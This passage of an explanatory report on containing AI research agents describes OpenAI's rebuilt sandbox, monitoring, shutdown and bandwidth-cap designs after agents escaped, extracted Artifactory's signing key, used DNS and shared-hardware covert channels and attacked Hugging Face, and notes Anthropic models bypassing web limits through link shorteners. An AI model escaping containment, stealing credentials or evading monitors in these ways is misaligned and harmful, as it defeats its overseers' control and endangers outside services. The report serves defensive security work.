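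Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI responded by blocking this route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also limited lookups to approved domains and record types. Testing a design like this means switching off one barrier and attacking the other. Some of OpenAI's autumn tests did roughly that, starting with an agent already out of its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and measuring whether it could still reach the internet.

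Giving each run its own credential limits the damage when an agent steals or misuses one. If the credential allows only downloads and expires when the run ends, an agent gains very little by stealing it.

The security of credentials depends on the signing key, the secret that makes them valid. In July, agents extracted Artifactory's key and could then create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out. The key should be on a separate machine that agents can't contact, because carefully issued credentials add little security if agents can take over the server that issues them.

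### OpenAI's rebuilt environment

OpenAI began changing its research environment on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It blocked ExploitGym from running and required every research container to use a micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine. At first it denied the containers all outgoing connections. It also cut them off from Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment.

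In August, OpenAI described an architecture built on the assumption that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. OpenAI also isolated, restricted or replaced the supporting services that agents could still contact, so that none would offer an easier way out.

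The August design kept a cached internet service for specific workflows. High-risk workloads could use it but could have no direct or transitive access to the internet. Other research could also use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approved the case. That suggests the service had an outside connection, so workloads could reach it and it could reach the internet, much as with Artifactory in July. The August design was safer because a separate barrier around the cluster could limit what the service contacted, but an agent that took over the service might still have gained whatever access that barrier allowed.

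In October OpenAI moved its most advanced training to a stored copy of the web. Engadget reports that agents still have browsers and coding tools, and can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet".

OpenAI has greatly narrowed what its models can reach, but it kept some connections for running and monitoring its experiments. Under the CNSS definition, any automated connection, however limited, means there is no air gap.

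In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, OpenAI reported that its agents in the autumn tests had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that would set off an alarm, so the claim depends on the monitors as well as the barriers.

The monitors may not be reliable. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to Diario TI, neither METR nor Redwood had verified the fixes.

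The changes slowed research considerably. OpenAI paused training twice, in the summer and in September, for a total of 25 days in a little over two months, although neither pause stopped all research. In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The financial cost is harder to judge. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, or about $14 million a day, so even the high figure is roughly one day's spending at that rate. The delays probably cost much more, but isolation was not the only reason for them, because OpenAI also used the time to improve its monitoring and test its models' alignment.

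Anthropic made a similar change on October 9, when it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Its review had found another case of models getting around a restriction through a permitted destination, this time by using link-shortening services to bypass the limits of their web-access tools. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in tests, but its engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

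Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Google's public response emphasised its existing safety checks. Gemini tends to stop once it identifies a company as real, which is welcome, but a network barrier outside the model would have worked even if Gemini had failed to make that identification.

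### Detection and shutdown

Monitoring can limit the damage after a barrier fails, provided somebody or something stops the agents in time. When OpenAI replayed its July records through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. A live alert then would have given staff plenty of time to stop them, since Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later.

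The September escape was a more realistic test because nobody knew about it in advance. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop it by hand.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of them. According to Mediafax, in some alerts an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was counted as a failure to get out. But the agent's requests had already left the environment, and an attack can do harm without returning anything useful to the attacker.

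OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. It would be safer to stop the run first and let a person restart it, since a false alarm in a test usually wastes only some time. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the people it alerts don't respond.

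The shutdown also has to work if an agent disables the monitor. In July, agents obtained tokens for the services that managed OpenAI's secrets and cloud permissions, and such access could help an agent switch off a monitor. One solution is to let each sandbox run for only a minute at a time unless the monitor renews its permission. If the monitor crashes or stops responding, the permission expires and the host stops the sandbox. An agent could still take over the monitor and renew its own permission, so the monitor needs its own machine and credentials.

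Stopping everything is hard in a large company. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack was shut down. Six days later, the company found another version of the model still running with little traffic. It is now building tools that can find and stop tests by the type of workload, agent or task. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys, such as a fake password, that no legitimate program has reason to use.

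### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Unlike most controls, a cap on outgoing traffic still works when an attacker controls every computer behind it. At 1 megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file of weights takes about 11.6 days to send. A separate device or the physical capacity of the cable must enforce the cap from outside the machines it restricts. The cap must also cover all exits together, because ten exits each capped at 1 megabyte per second would let the same file out in about 28 hours.

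The cap barely restrains an agent's actions. A 100-kilobyte command takes a tenth of a second to send at the same speed, and the 20 questions that OpenAI's model sent to a chatbot in September would easily have fitted under any practical limit.

How tight the cap can be depends on what the cluster does. Edher's talk concerned a research cluster, where legitimate outgoing traffic is only megabytes per second. A cluster that serves customers also has to send them answers. Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model's weights. A cap high enough for all of this text would allow a thief who used the whole connection to take the weights in about a day.

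The paper proposes compressing outgoing text and lowering the cap to match. A language model can do the compression by predicting each next word, since a predictable word takes very few bits to record. Weights are harder to compress than text, so the lower cap slows a thief more than it slows customers. The table shows the paper's estimates of how long the theft would take.

| How the company compresses its text | Time to send out 1 TB of weights |
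|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day |
| Prediction by a general language model | 5 days |
| Prediction by models tuned to each subject | 10 days |
| A model first rewrites its answer more briefly | 20 days |
| A small model asks a large one yes-or-no questions | 250 days |

The last method isn't ready for use. The small model drafts an answer and improves it using one-bit replies from the large model. On harder sets of problems, this recovered only 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models. The rewriting method also changes the text customers receive, which may be acceptable for a chat reply but not for a legal document or a program. Ten days is therefore a more realistic figure for a general service than 250.

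Readers disputed the proposal's estimates. One put output at 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day and the size of a model's weights in the same range, so the ratio could be better or worse than the proposal's estimate. Another pointed out that a thief could hardly use all the traffic for a day without customers noticing that every request had failed. On that view, the risk depends on how much spare capacity the company leaves for busy periods and how long a thief can use it undetected.

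Rinberg replied that a cap can allow short bursts while limiting the daily total, and that a program to enforce it should need fewer than 200 lines of code. The program's simplicity is a large part of its value, because engineers can thoroughly check code that short. Compression software is much more complicated, but a flaw in it needn't weaken the protection as long as a separate device enforces the cap.

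Small files remain exposed. Companies often adapt a model by adding a small set of weights, which may take up only 100 megabytes. If a customer runs the model on its own premises and sends out a gigabyte of ordinary traffic a day, a thief could take the added weights in 2.4 hours.

### The arithmetic of layers

If two barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. In the illustrative failure model used earlier for containment software, one layer has a 23 percent chance of failing within a year, so the chance that two independent layers both fail is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 percent. The benefit of the second layer shrinks as models improve.

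| Time since the start | One layer has failed | Two layers have both failed | Three layers have all failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 years | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 3 years | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.7% |

After three years, the extra layers have almost no effect. Adding weak barriers can't make up for years of improvement in the models that attack them, so the company has to keep repairing or replacing its existing barriers.

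The table assumes that nobody repairs a layer after an agent gets through it. If staff instead always detected a failure and restored the layer within a week, an agent could get out only if both layers failed within a week of each other. With the same 23 percent chance of each layer failing in the first year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of an escape would drop from about 5 percent to roughly a quarter of 1 percent. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since an agent that has defeated one layer can immediately concentrate on the other. But it shows why detection makes layers so much more effective, and why OpenAI's two-month delay in dealing with the message board mattered so much.

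The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the layers fail independently. Suppose that one administrator account controls both layers, and that an agent has a 10 percent chance of taking it over within a year. The chance of an escape becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 15 percent, nearly three times the original figure. A third layer under the same account would lower it only to about 11 percent, and no number of extra layers could bring it below 10 percent. Giving each layer its own administrator would reduce the risk more than adding several layers under the shared account.

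OpenAI's environment had several shared parts of this kind. Many workloads used one credential, the Artifactory container relied on its host's kernel, and the same administrator access let agents change both the containers and the network.

Shared hardware can cause the same problem. Tom's Hardware reports that, besides the processor-cache channel described earlier, OpenAI's attacking agents found channels that used the timing of shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates in the offline copy of the web. Most of these channels were slow, and in most of the tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method.

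Buying the layers from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either. During the same tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library built into several unrelated programs, including the proxy software Envoy and the programming platform Node.js. If a company used a proxy built on Envoy and a package server built on Node.js as two separate barriers, one flaw in Brotli could defeat both. Engineers should therefore check whether the layers share libraries, credentials, hardware or administrators before multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure.

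### Matching isolation to the work

Giving every experiment the strictest isolation would waste money and slow down work that poses little danger. OpenAI already separates its workloads to some extent. In August it applied its strictest safeguards to all work involving Astra or specialised hacking models, and to all other cyber-related work. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environment first.

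A company could sort its work by how much harm an escaped agent might do and how much network access the task needs.

| Work | Danger from an agent's actions | Network access needed | Suitable isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests without safeguards | High | None, if staff copy in the tools and targets | A disconnected room |
| Reinforcement learning on the most advanced models | High | Fast links within the cluster, packages and stored web pages | Virtual machines, frozen snapshots, two independent network barriers and automatic shutdown |
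| Tests of web browsing with safeguards on | Moderate | Some live sites | Separate sandbox machines, a short allow-list and a monitor that can block actions |
| Routine work with older, well-tested models | Low | Often the live internet | An ordinary sandbox with monitoring |
| Pretraining, with no tools | Very low | Links within the cluster and supporting services | A bandwidth cap and strict control of the weights |

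The difficult case is a hacking test that combines a dangerous model, no safeguards and a real need for the live internet. None of these rows fits it. A company should usually replace the live sites with a simulation or not run the test.

Sorting also depends on judging a model correctly before anyone has tested it. AISI gave its agents open internet access partly because it relied on a judgement made for earlier models. A new model should therefore start in the strictest tier and move down only when there is evidence that this is safe. OpenAI similarly relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

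The best-known scale ranks attackers instead of experiments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory could stop from stealing its weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by leading state attackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

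As TechRadar points out, these levels concern the theft of weights, not whether a sandbox will hold an agent. A laboratory could protect its weights well with a tight bandwidth cap and strict access rules and still let an agent send a harmful 100-kilobyte command. The two aims overlap at the top of the scale, where RAND's proposals include completely isolated networks for training and research. The industry task force described earlier hoped to make level 5 available to US laboratories by around 2028.

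A company can disconnect its most dangerous tests before then. A room for a thousand agents needs about $5.5 million of accelerators by the rough estimate given earlier, which a company with a large fleet could afford to set aside. The largest reinforcement-learning runs would need an air gap around the main cluster. Until a company can build that, disconnecting only the sandbox machines is the cheaper step.
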